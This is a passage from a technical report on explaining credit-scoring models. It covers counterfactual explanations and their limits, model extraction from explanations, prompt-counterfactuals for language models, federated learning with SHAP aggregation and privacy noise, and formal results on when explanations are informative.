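The counterfactual income of 65,000 euros assumes that everything else stays the same, including the debt ratio. The applicant now spends half of 38,000 euros on debts, or 19,000 a year. At the same ratio, someone with an income of 65,000 spends 32,500. If the applicant got a pay rise and kept repaying 19,000, the ratio would fall, and an income of about 49,300 would be enough. So although the counterfactual is correct for the formula, as a forecast it overstates the income needed by more than 15,000 euros.

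Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating the features as independent. They defend this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly because errors in a file often are independent. For example, a clerk who mistypes an income does not change the debt ratio. This argument is good for an applicant who is looking for a mistake, but weak for one who is planning a pay rise. They concede that linked features can make counterfactuals less useful as guides to future behaviour.

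A counterfactual also does not show that a feature causes the predicted outcome. In another of their examples, a network that predicts diabetes would have given a woman a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This does not show that changing her insulin would change her risk of diabetes.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 participants in total. Participants who read counterfactuals about a system's predictions became more likely to see the features it used as causes in the real world, although nothing they had read justified this. Telling them that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causes, weakened the effect. Lenders could add a sentence like that to their letters at almost no cost.

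### Searching for several answers, and for possible ones

Because a single counterfactual hides the alternatives, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several. Their own method starts the search from different random points and keeps the different answers it reaches. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the search itself. Their tool, DiCE, looks for a set of k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ that together minimise

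(1/k) Σ yloss( f(cᵢ), y ) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The function yloss penalises counterfactuals that do not get the desired decision y, and the middle term penalises distance from the real file. The last term rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a matrix K whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant is zero if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart. With the distances in the left column above, det(K) is 0.17 for the pair "income 65" and "income 66", and 0.98 for the pair "income 65" and "debt ratio 16".

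DiCE lets users set a range for each feature or list the features that may change. A lender could therefore give applicants a say in which changes the explanation names.

The original DiCE follows the model's slopes, so, like integrated gradients, it does not suit decision trees. Other methods fill the gap:

- Integer programming states the search as a set of equations in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and hands it to a standard solver. Chris Russell used it to find diverse counterfactuals for linear models.
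- Evolutionary methods alter many candidate files at random, keep the best and repeat. They are common for tree models and for features that are categories.
- CFNOW, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes, first looks for any file that changes the decision, however distant, and then improves it.

The nearest file that would reverse the decision may also be one that nobody could have. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to obtain a higher degree and become younger, and they filter out results that break known causal rules. Wachter and colleagues note that in image recognition, the same mathematics produces changes too small for people to see that make a network mislabel a picture. The altered picture is extremely close to the original, but it differs from real photographs in ways the network detects, and it is useless as an explanation.

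### Why the best answer can be out of reach

Anyone can find the nearest counterfactual for the invented model by hand. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected results for other kinds of model in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A computer can find the nearest counterfactual quickly for a single decision tree or a linear model. For neural networks and combinations of many trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

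Finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear model is easy, but it becomes computationally hard if the counterfactual must also pass a plausibility check, at least when the check is a neural network. For a monotonic model, such as one that never lowers the score when income rises, an algorithm can find one counterfactual quickly, but listing all of them is hard.

Artelt and colleagues proved that, for models with yes-or-no inputs, even finding an approximately best counterfactual is too hard to do quickly in general. They scored each counterfactual by combining how far it misses the desired output with how much it changes the inputs, so lower scores are better. If certain hard problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed, then no fast method can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial, such as n². The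 theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by its most similar past cases. The proofs turn a known hard logic puzzle into a model, so that finding a good counterfactual for the model would solve the puzzle.

These are worst cases that involve models built to encode a puzzle, and a lender's model is not built that way. The search is also much smaller if the lender only wants short explanations. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer can try them all. The theorem does not establish how well the usual methods work with continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues themselves recommend looking for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. This is sensible, but a lender that does so should not describe the result as the smallest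 change that would have reversed the decision.

### How long a counterfactual stays true

A nearest counterfactual lies right on the model's decision boundary, so a slight change to the file or the model can undo it. If the lender raised its threshold from 40 to 45, an income of 65 would no longer be enough. Researchers have responded with robust counterfactuals, which must work for a whole set of models that the lender might plausibly use later:

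minimise the cost of the change, so that h′(changed file) = approval for every model h′ in the set

If the set includes the invented model with a threshold of 45, the robust answer is an income of 70. This gives the applicant a safer target, but it is 5,000 euros higher than the present model requires, and it explains less accurately why that model refused the loan.

Tests of DiCE have had mixed results. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's counterfactuals on two credit datasets changed the decision, but on hospital triage data as few as 68% did. Importance scores derived from the counterfactuals hardly changed with the weight on variety, with correlations above 0.96. DiCE therefore seems consistent about which features matter, though one applicant's list of target values could still differ between runs. *DiCE-Extended* (2025)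 found that models performed notably worse on DiCE's counterfactuals than on the original data, and suggests that the counterfactuals do not always match the models' decision boundaries. A lender can check for this by running each counterfactual through its own model before sending it.

### What one counterfactual leaves out

A second lender might approve everyone who earns at least 65,000 euros and ignore everything else. It would refuse the same applicant and could send the same explanation: "With an income of 65,000 euros, you would have received the loan." The applicant could not tell from the letter which lender had penalised the missed payment. The explanation identifies one point on the approval side of the decision boundary, but not the weight of any feature or the other changes that would lead to approval. It also gives no reason to think the boundary is in the right place.

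A counterfactual reveals more about a model if it is provably the nearest one to the applicant's file. Günther and colleagues show that for complex models, a counterfactual found without this proof shows the model's decision only for the altered file it describes. In their example, a random forest approves the counterfactual but rejects files very close to it. A provably nearest counterfactual also shows that the model would reject every file closer to the applicant's. But practical tools rely on searches that do not prove a counterfactual is the nearest.

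In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) set out nine properties that a method might have, derived five types of counterfactual from them, and proved that no method can have all nine. Nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which names new values that reverse the decision if the rest of the file stays the same. An income of 65 would reverse the decision for the invented applicant, but it doesn't guarantee approval for others. Someone with that income, the same debt ratio and two missed payments would score 30.

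A stronger type of explanation gives values that guarantee a different decision for anybody who has them. Another type identifies facts in the current file that would reverse the decision if they changed in any way. The invented applicant has no such facts, because income, debts and missed payments could all get worse without reversing the decision. Methods that offer these stronger guarantees therefore produce no explanation for some people.

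Several counterfactuals together reveal more about a model than one does. Mothilal and colleagues trained a very simple model only on the counterfactuals DiCE generated for a person, and it matched the original model on similar inputs about as well as LIME did. Counterfactuals can therefore also help someone who wants to copy the model.

### Copying a model from its explanations

One counterfactual explanation can be enough to reconstruct a linear model. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* for exact nearest counterfactuals under smooth distances, such as straight-line distance.

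For people without missed payments, the invented lender approves an application if income, in thousands of euros, minus half the debt ratio is at least 20. One applicant has an income of 38 and a debt ratio of 50. The nearest approved file by straight-line distance has an income of 43.6 and a debt ratio of 47.2. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the two changes, 5.6 and 2.8, are in the same proportion as the rule's weights. An outsider can therefore work out the whole rule from this one explanation, because the changes show that a thousand euros of income counts twice as much as a point of debt ratio, and the cut-off is then 43.6 − 0.5 × 47.2 = 20.

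With the Manhattan distance, the nearest file has an income of 45 and an unchanged debt ratio, which leaves the exact weight of the debt ratio unknown. Otto and colleagues show that an outsider then needs at most one more counterfactual than there are features, or three in this example. For robust counterfactuals, the total number of queries doubles. The Manhattan distance, which Wachter and colleagues chose for readability, therefore also protects the lender better. The results assume that every feature can take any numerical value, which is not true of missed payments.

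Tree models take more effort to copy, but *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that copies them perfectly. The attack starts with the space of all possible files, asks for the nearest counterfactual to the file in the middle, and cuts the space in two where the decision changes. It repeats this in each part until no part contains a counterfactual. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of cuts on each feature. Three features with ten cuts each would need roughly a thousand queries, and ten such features would need roughly ten billion.

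An ordinary applicant can't copy a model this way. The attacker has to submit invented files and restrict the search to chosen regions, so the danger comes mainly from online tools that allow unlimited queries, not from refusal letters. Lenders also usually explain only refusals, and *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) notes that copying is harder when counterfactuals are available for just one side of the boundary. A bank overstates the risk of copying if it cites it as a reason to give applicants no counterfactual at all.

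Counterfactuals can also expose other customers' data. Wachter and colleagues argue that they need not disclose anything about other people, which is true if an algorithm makes up the changed file. But some methods use a real person from the data as the counterfactual, which would give one customer's file to another unless it was anonymised. Otto and colleagues cite work on anonymising these counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes reconstruct sensitive training data from a trained model, so copying a model could also be a step towards obtaining that data.

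### Counterfactuals for models that write text

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, list four obstacles to using counterfactuals to explain a language model's output. When a model writes a paragraph, it makes no yes-or-no decision that a counterfactual could reverse. The input is a text in which order matters, not a set of features. Someone has to decide what should replace a deleted word. And the same prompt can produce a different output each time, so a change in the output may have nothing to do with the change in the prompt.

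One method attaches a classifier to a language model to check the output for some property, such as negative sentiment, and treats the two as a single model. It runs each prompt many times and combines the results into a score. A counterfactual is a smallest set of words or sentences whose removal from the prompt moves that score past a threshold.

In their example, the language model GPT-2 was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were negative on average, though some were not. Removing the word "horrible" made the average positive, so that word is the explanation, but many of the stories were still negative. If the question had been how to make very negative stories rare, the method would have given a different answer or none. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of threshold, as it depends on the choice of distance for loans.

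The algorithm masks each part of the prompt in turn, reruns the model and records the score. If masking a single part is not enough, or the user wants more explanations, it tries combinations, starting with the smallest. Goethals and colleagues tested it on two small open models. Explanations for toxic and politically slanted output averaged just over one word. For sentiment, they masked whole sentences, and the explanations averaged just over two sentences. A lender could use the same method on a language model that drafts credit assessments, with a classifier that marks each draft as favourable or unfavourable.

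The political test used ten runs for each version of a news headline and looked for words whose masking brought the number of right-leaning articles below five. Ten runs are too few for borderline prompts. If a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking a word has no effect, ten runs will still produce fewer than five such articles about one time in six, and the algorithm will report the word as an explanation. The toxicity test used 100 runs, which is a better minimum for anyone who has to defend the result.

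## Federated learning, which trains a model without pooling the data

Federated learning lets several banks train one credit model on data from all their customers while each bank keeps its own files. Privacy law and competition give the banks good reasons not to copy those files into a shared database. Although federated learning does not explain the model's decisions, it affects who can explain them, because some explanation methods need data that no single party holds.

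### A round of training

EDPS and AEPD's *Federated Learning* (2025), a joint paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, describes training with a central server. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its new parameters, or the changes to them.
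4. The server combines these into one model, which starts the next round.

Training ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the model performs well enough. Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, give the formula for federated averaging, a widely used way to combine the clients' models:

θᵣ₊₁ = Σ (n_c / n) θ_c

Here θ_c stands for the parameters client c sends back, n_c is its number of training cases, n is the total for all participating clients, and θᵣ₊₁ is the model for the next round. Suppose a bank with 3,000 customers finds that each point of debt ratio should lower a customer's score by 0.4 points, and a bank with 1,000 customers finds 0.6. The shared model then uses 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45.

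Averaging parameters can produce a model that behaves like neither bank's version. Suppose two equally large banks both learn the extra ten-point penalty for a missed payment, but one applies it above a debt ratio of 30 and the other above 50. The averaged threshold is 40. For an applicant with a ratio of 45 and a missed payment, the banks' own versions would deduct ten points and zero, an average of five, but the averaged model deducts ten. The combined model therefore needs its own testing and explanation.

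### Same features or same people

In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same features about different people, like banks that each record income, debts and missed payments for their own customers. In vertical federated learning, they hold different features about the same people. A lender might know an applicant's income and debts while a credit bureau knows about missed payments.

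The clients can be a few organisations or many personal devices, such as phones that jointly train a speech model. Credit scoring would normally involve a few organisations. In the horizontal case, each lender has complete files on its own applicants, so explanation poses far fewer problems than in the vertical case.

### What can leak from the updates

Federated learning keeps raw data with the client, but the updates can still reveal personal data. In an extreme case, a bank trains a linear scoring formula on one customer and sends the server the gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes with each parameter. The gradient for each feature's weight is twice the error times the customer's value for that feature, and the gradient for the starting value is twice the error. If the customer is the invented applicant and the error is 3, the server receives 228, 300, 6 and 6.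 Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives an income of 38, a debt ratio of 50 and one missed payment.

Real updates usually combine data from many customers over many training steps, which makes it much harder to reconstruct the training data. EDPS and AEPD say that attackers can reconstruct only a fraction of it and that their success depends on the setup. Attackers may also be able to infer whether a particular person was in the training data. The clients' own models are more exposed than the combined one, especially early in training. EDPS and AEPD therefore warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous.

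Clients can encrypt their updates so that the server can read only their total, or add random noise during training. Both methods reduce the risk but make it harder to find out what went wrong in a model. Even without these protections, nobody can compare the banks' records directly to check whether one bank's data are faulty.

### Does federation make a model easier to understand?

A neural network trained this way is as opaque as any other. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies, published up to April 2023, that combined federated learning with explainable AI. Only one measured how federation affects explanations. That study predicted the length of taxi trips and found that the clients' local models ranked features differently, while their averaged attributions were consistent with those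 of a centrally trained model. Only nine of the 37 used a real federated network instead of simulating one.

SHAP compares a person with background data, which the server in federated learning does not have. The clients can together build a small set of representative cases to serve as that background. Ducange and colleagues (2026) report in *Federated SHAP* that, on tabular data, this brought SHAP values up to three times closer to the centralised ones than randomly generated background cases did. However, the server then holds a summary of the clients' customers, which may itself be sensitive.

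A lender in a horizontal federation can explain its own refusals without help from the other clients. It has the finished model, the applicant's whole file and its own customers' records to use as background data. It can also search for counterfactuals, which need no background data. It needs the other clients only if the explanation must compare the applicant with customers from the whole federation.

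### When averaging explanations gives the pooled answer

Suppose two equally large banks share the invented credit model. Everyone at Bank A matches the baseline that scores 45, and everyone at Bank B matches the baseline that scores 55. The earlier table of baselines gives each bank's Shapley values for the refused applicant. Averaged across the two banks, these are −12 for income, −7.5 for the debt ratio and −17.5 for the missed payment, or −37 in total. Pooling the customers would give the same result, since the applicant's score of 13 is 37 below their average of 50.

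This works for any model if the banks use interventional SHAP. Let vᵢ(S) be its value function, calculated with bank i's customers as the background data. An average over everyone's customers is the weighted average of the banks' averages, with each bank's share of the customers as its weight wᵢ. The pooled value function is therefore v(S) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(S) for every group of features S. Shapley's formula only subtracts these values, multiplies them by fixed fractions and adds the results, so the same weights carry through to each feature's share:

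φⱼ(pooled) = Σ wᵢ φⱼ(bank i)

Each bank's weight has to match its share of the customers. If Bank A had three times as many customers as Bank B, the pooled values would be −7, −11.25 and −16.25. The banks also have to calculate their values exactly, or at least use samples that represent their customers well.

In this example, someone who applied to both banks would get the same score from the same model, but Bank B could name income as the main reason while Bank A hardly mentioned it. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) warns that explanations can make sense locally and still be inconsistent across the federation. Banks that share a model could agree on common background data, but they would first have to decide whose customers an applicant should be compared with.

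### Why the conditional form breaks this rule

Conditional SHAP averages only over people who match the applicant on the features in S. The number of matching people can differ between banks and change with S.

Suppose Bank C has ten customers. Nine earn 80,000 euros, and only one of those nine lives in the south of the city. The tenth earns 40,000 and also lives in the south. All ten customers of Bank D earn 40,000, and eight of them live in the south. The applicant earns 40,000 and lives in the south. Everyone, including the applicant, has the same debt ratio and no missed payments. The model's output does not depend on district.

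| Conditional SHAP | Bank C | Bank D | Average | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −28 | 0 | −14 | −11 |
| District | −8 | 0 | −4 | −7 |
| Total | −36 | 0 | −18 | −18 |

The averaged and pooled values have the same total but divide it differently between income and district. Eight of the ten southerners are customers of Bank D, so the pooled average for the south depends mostly on Bank D, while the simple average gives each bank half the weight. Changing the weights would not remove the difference, because Bank D's values are both zero and any weighted average therefore keeps Bank C's ratio of 28 to 8, whereas the pooled ratio is 11 to 7. With interventional SHAP, the averaged and pooled values would both be −18 for income and 0 for district.

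The banks could recover the conditional result by reporting, for every group of features, how many customers match and their average score. But 20 features form more than a million groups, and small counts expose individuals. Bank C has only one southern customer who earns 40,000, so the average it reports for that group would be that person's score.

### Choosing the best explainers

In iFLASH, which Bonsignori and colleagues propose, the server sends the case to every client. Each client computes SHAP values with its own background data and tests their faithfulness by replacing one feature at a time with its local average. Faithfulness is high if the features with the largest attributions also change the model's output most. The clients send their SHAP values and test results to the server, which weights or filters the SHAP values by faithfulness. One version averages only the most faithful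 quarter.

The tests of iFLASH used five datasets, with 12 or 16 clients in some experiments and 50 to 150 in others. On a task of sorting beans into seven types, with 12 clients holding similar data, the top-quarter version ranked 1.6 on average among 11 methods, where 1 is best. Simple averaging ranked 6.9, and an explainer with access to all the data ranked 8.6. With 70 clients holding moderately different data on Dutch incomes, simple averaging did better than the top-quarter version, ranking 4.1 against 5.2 among nine methods.

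Explanations from a few clients scored higher on faithfulness than those from the pooled data, but the server had selected those clients by faithfulness, which gave the method an advantage. On the bean data, the average faithfulness was negative for every method, so even the best method was a poor guide to the model by this measure.

Selecting clients also changes the comparison in the explanation. If the server dropped Bank B from the earlier example, the applicant's missed payment would tie with the debt ratio instead of ranking first. The lender would have to tell the applicant which banks' customers it had used for the comparison, and the selection could differ for the next applicant.

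In credit, a more serious problem is that every client sees the case being explained, so an applicant who asks one bank for an explanation would have their file sent to all its competitors. iFLASH protects the training data to the same extent as ordinary federated learning, but it does little to protect the applicant's privacy.

### Comparing the model's behaviour across clients

Federation can help developers notice that a model works differently in different places. *Explainable Federated Learning*, by Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, adapts SAGE, a global method that divides the model's reduction in prediction error among the features. Each client computes SAGE values on its own data, and the server averages them, weighted by client size.

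This average generally differs from the pooled result, even though SAGE fills in absent features much as interventional SHAP does. SAGE explains a model's performance on many people, so a pooled calculation also compares Bank A's customers with Bank B's, which neither bank can do alone. Jagtani and colleagues show that the part of the gap due to local background data is at most Lⱼ Σ wᵢ d(Dᵢ, D), where d measures how far client i's data are from the pooled data and Lⱼ measures how sensitive feature j's value is to such differences.

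In tests on six datasets, the average error was between 0.002 and 0.011. The correlation between the federated and pooled feature rankings was 0.92 on German credit data but only 0.51 on wine data. All the clients in these tests had similar data, which is the easiest case.

An average can also hide changes at individual clients. In one simulation, a feature became more important at some clients and less important at others, and its average importance barely moved. Jagtani and colleagues therefore compared the whole spread of client results with the spread in recent rounds. They used the spread of the clients' prediction errors to detect when the relationship between features and outcomes had changed. Their detector scored 0.97 on average, where 1 is perfect, against 0.78 for the best standard method. Finding the feature responsible was harder, particularly on the credit data, where none of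 the six ranking methods scored above 0.52.

For a group of lenders, this could reveal that a shared model had stopped working at one bank after a local recession. That would help the lenders maintain the model, but a refused applicant would learn nothing about their own case from it.

### Shared rules and shared interpretable models

Clients can also send rules instead of attributions. In *GLOR-FLEX*, by Haffar, Naretto and colleagues, four clients each extracted a decision tree with TREPAN, the algorithm described earlier. Each client sent the server its tree's rules and 1,000 artificial records, and the server used the records to test and merge the rules.

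On census income data split evenly between the clients, the 1,174 merged rules had a fidelity of 85% at the recommended setting. A single tree trained on the artificial records had only 31 rules, but its fidelity was 64%. Haffar and colleagues intend the rules for experts and argue that a complex network needs many of them. An expert could look up the rules that apply to one case, but the whole list is too long to read as a description of the model.

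The clients would do better to train an interpretable model together from the start. This is easy with a linear formula, because averaging the weights gives another linear formula of the same length, whose score is the average of the clients' scores. Several banks could train a points table this way, and each could then show applicants exactly how it calculated their score. Rule-based models are harder to combine. One study in the review by Lopez-Ramos and colleagues found that a rule system trained across clients needed more rules on average than one trained centrally.

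### How privacy noise affects attributions

Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues present a method called FastSHAP++ in *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability*. The clients jointly train a surrogate of the model and then a second network that predicts Shapley values. Once trained, the second network can explain a case without the clients' help, so each case doesn't have to be sent to every client.

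The clients add noise in training to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result can depend on any one record:

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, and O is any set of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ.

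The experiments used census data spread across about 50 clients. The table shows how many of the five most important features stayed the same when the clients added noise. The last row shows the overlap that random choices would produce, calculated for this report from the number of features in each dataset.

| Noise in the explanation network | Dutch incomes | US incomes | US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
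| ε = 0.1 (most noise) | 44% | 66% | 41% |
| ε = 1 | 60% | 76% | 73% |
| ε = 5 | 61% | 80% | 66% |
| None | 61% | 82% | 69% |
| Random choice | 42% | 45% | 29% |

The row without noise in the explanation network still falls well short of 100% because it includes noise in the surrogate. At the strongest privacy setting, the top five features for the Dutch data were hardly better than five picked at random.

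Bonsignori and colleagues consider the results acceptable from ε = 1 upwards. That threshold seems low for refusal letters. At ε = 1 on the Dutch data, two of the top five features typically changed, and the correlation between the full rankings was only 0.27. A US lender that has to state its principal reasons could easily name the wrong ones. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than ε = 1 suggests, because the model, the surrogate and the explanation network each use the customers' data. Their values of ε add up to 3, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 20 instead of 2.7.

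### When no party sees all the inputs

In the vertical case, even one exact explanation can reveal private data. Suppose the lender knows the invented applicant's income and debt ratio, and only the credit bureau knows about the missed payment. The lender can calculate 20 + 38 − 25 = 33 points. If it knows the formula and learns that the final score is 13, it can infer from the 20-point difference that the applicant has missed one payment.

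Haffar and colleagues describe an earlier method by Wang that gives a party a Shapley value for each of its own features and a single combined value for everyone else's. With the baseline that scores 45, the lender would see −2 for income, −15 for the debt ratio and −15 for "bureau data". If the bureau supplied many features, the lender could not tell which ones counted against the applicant. A letter that gave only the combined value for the bureau's data would not help the applicant find a wrongly recorded payment.

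*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AI for Decision Tree Models* (Jetchev and Vuille, 2025) describes a way to compute SHAP values for tree models through secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together while keeping their inputs secret. The lender and the bureau would still have to decide who receives the result. The applicant is a sensible choice, because the data are about them. Each party could explain its own features to the applicant, and one of them would also have to explain the penalty that depends on both parties' features.

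In the EU, a lender that lacks the credit bureau's data still has to explain its assessment for a consumer loan, and the bureau may have to explain it too. If the two jointly decide why and how to process the data, the GDPR makes them joint controllers, and applicants can exercise their rights against either one. Depending on their arrangement, they may be joint controllers for the lending decision as well as for training. They should agree before training on who will answer requests and what information the other must supply, because a lender that waits until it has refused a loan may be unable to obtain the reasons.

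### What the data protection authorities endorse

The EDPS and AEPD say that federated learning "may contribute" to data minimisation, the GDPR principle that controllers should process no more personal data than they need. Clients send model updates instead of whole datasets, so a breach at one client is unlikely to expose everyone's data. But federation does not reduce how much of its own customers' data each client processes, and that processing still needs a legal basis, security and transparency.

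The paper also says that federated learning can increase transparency, meaning that people can see more clearly which of their data a controller uses, when and for what purpose. It does not discuss how to explain an individual decision, though a lender might mistake the point about transparency for help with that. Nor does it set out an EDPS policy position. The EDPS covers explainable AI in a separate issue of its *TechDispatch* series, from November 2023.

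A bank can therefore cite the paper to support keeping its customers' files in-house, if it also addresses the information that leaks through model updates. If a refused applicant asks for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, the bank cannot answer the request by explaining where the training data were stored.

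## How much an explanation tells about the model, and who can check it

An applicant who reads that an income of 65,000 euros would have secured the loan will probably draw further conclusions, such as that 70,000 would also be enough, or that a colleague with the same debts and a salary of 65,000 can expect approval. These are guesses about how the model treats other applications. Günther and colleagues, in a framework revised in November 2026, ask when an explanation supports such conclusions.

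### What an explanation rules out

The framework starts from what the recipient already knows about the model. This is a set F of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees. The decision on the applicant's file x₀ shrinks the set, and an explanation may shrink it further:

F_predict = the models in F that give x₀ the same output as the real model

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct

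Nearly every explanation excludes a few models, which means little if infinitely many remain. Günther and colleagues therefore look at predictions for other people. They draw a random sample S and compare the combinations of outputs that the two sets of models could give to the people in it. The explanation is informative if

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means "is contained in and smaller than", so an explanation passes this test only if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it rules out at least one combination of outputs. "Your score was 13" is perfectly faithful but fails because it only repeats the output.

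The income counterfactual also fails if the applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. A large enough tree can put ten other people picked at random, the applicant's real file, and the file with an income of 65 all in separate branches. It can then give the ten people any combination of approvals and refusals and still match the letter, so the letter does not rule out any of these combinations.

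If the tree has only one split, however, that split must be on income, with a cut-off between 38 and 65, because the two files in the letter differ only in income. Everyone who earns 65 or more gets the loan and everyone who earns 38 or less does not, whatever their debts.

A tree with K levels of questions falls between these extremes, with at most 2^K end points. If a sample already needs all of them, none is left for the changed file. Some combination is then impossible, which makes the counterfactual informative. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for several kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule that applies to the person, together with the share of people it applies to who get the same decision.

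| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the person's file | Any smooth function, even one whose slopes have a limit | That slopes have a limit and cannot change too fast |
| Interventional SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no such result) | Only that the model is a tree |
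| Any change that reverses the decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's maximum depth, or the changed file's score and a limit on how fast scores change |
| Provably nearest change | (no such result) | Only that the model is a tree or a continuous function |

Suppose a loan score rises by one point per thousand euros, apart from ripples a hundredth of a point high. The ripples would hardly ever affect anyone's loan, but they can be steep enough to make the slope at exactly 38,000 euros −5 points per thousand euros instead of 1.

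Interventional SHAP runs the model on many files, but apart from the average output, its values depend only on the model's outputs for files that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features vary continuously, a random person has practically no chance of sharing an income of 38,211.47 euros. A deep tree can therefore give any results to the people in the sample and keep the SHAP values the same by adjusting its outputs elsewhere. This happens even in an additive model, where each SHAP value is that feature's contribution minus its average. If the contribution can jump at any point, its value at 38,001 euros cannot be inferred from its value at 38,000. The proof does not directly cover features such as missed payments, for which many people share the same value.

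### The nearest change settles a region

In their abstract, Günther and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations in general as uninformative for differentiable functions, but their theorem covers only "weak" counterfactuals, meaning any changed file that reverses the decision. It does not apply to "strong" counterfactuals, which are provably the nearest such files, so any file closer to the original must receive the same decision as the original.

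The distance between files can be measured on a scale where 10,000 euros of income, 10 percentage points of debt ratio and one missed payment each count as 1. On this scale, the approved file nearest to the invented applicant is 1.7 away, with an income of 45,000 euros and no missed payments. Someone with an income of 50,000 euros, a debt ratio of 46% and one missed payment is only 1.6 away, so anyone who knows the scale can infer that this person would be refused too. But the lender would have to disclose the scale and prove that its search missed no closer approved file.

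A weak counterfactual can also show the decision for a whole region of files if the lender adds a guarantee. Suppose a lender guarantees that changing income by a thousand euros or the debt ratio by one point never moves the score by more than one point. If its letter describes a file that would score ten points above the threshold, every file fewer than ten such changes away would also pass. A file exactly on the threshold, like the one with an income of 65, leaves no margin. A lender could instead guarantee that better values never lower a score. The income letter would then show that everyone with an income of at least 65, a debt ratio of at most 50 and no more than one missed payment gets the loan.

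An explanation is "uninformative" here if nothing follows from it with certainty. If an anchor holds for all but 5% of the people it covers, a random person it covers still has a 95% chance of the same decision, which most people would call information. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work. Because they count only certain conclusions, their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

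An explanation can meet the definition of "informative" and still be of little practical use. A sum of 300 trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree with up to 1,800 levels. Because that depth is limited, explanations of the sum meet the definition, but an applicant could not use the limit to work out anybody's result. The framework does not yet measure how informative an explanation is, and Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

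### One attribution can fit opposite models

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem, that reading an attribution is not guaranteed to beat guessing, in terms of two rates. Suppose a user wants to know whether a score rises or falls when income rises slightly. Sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising a model whose score falls, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising one whose score rises. For a user who relies on SHAP, integrated gradients or a similar method,

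specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 50% for both, and always answering "falls" gives 100% for the first and 0% for the second, so someone who ignores the attribution can already reach this limit.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so the single feature gets the whole difference. An attribution of −10 means that the applicant scores 10 points below average. Near the applicant's value, the score could rise or fall as the feature increases, because the model's scores for more distant values can bring the average to any level. The proof extends this construction to models with many features.

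Bilodeau and colleagues also showed that errors can be common on average, not just in the worst case. For a family of very simple curves, they found baselines that give the attribution the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In one example, the curves are ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and half the baseline values are 0.8 and half are −0.8. At x = 1, the sign is wrong for 31% of the curves.

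The experiments used ten neural networks trained on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. Each explanation method's answers were checked by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions from it. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

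Changing the inputs and rerunning the model is a reliable way to test how it responds, but it can take many runs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of the models that react noticeably to a 5% change, with no false alarms, provided that outputs cannot change too fast. A lender can run this test on its own model, but an applicant usually cannot run the model at all.

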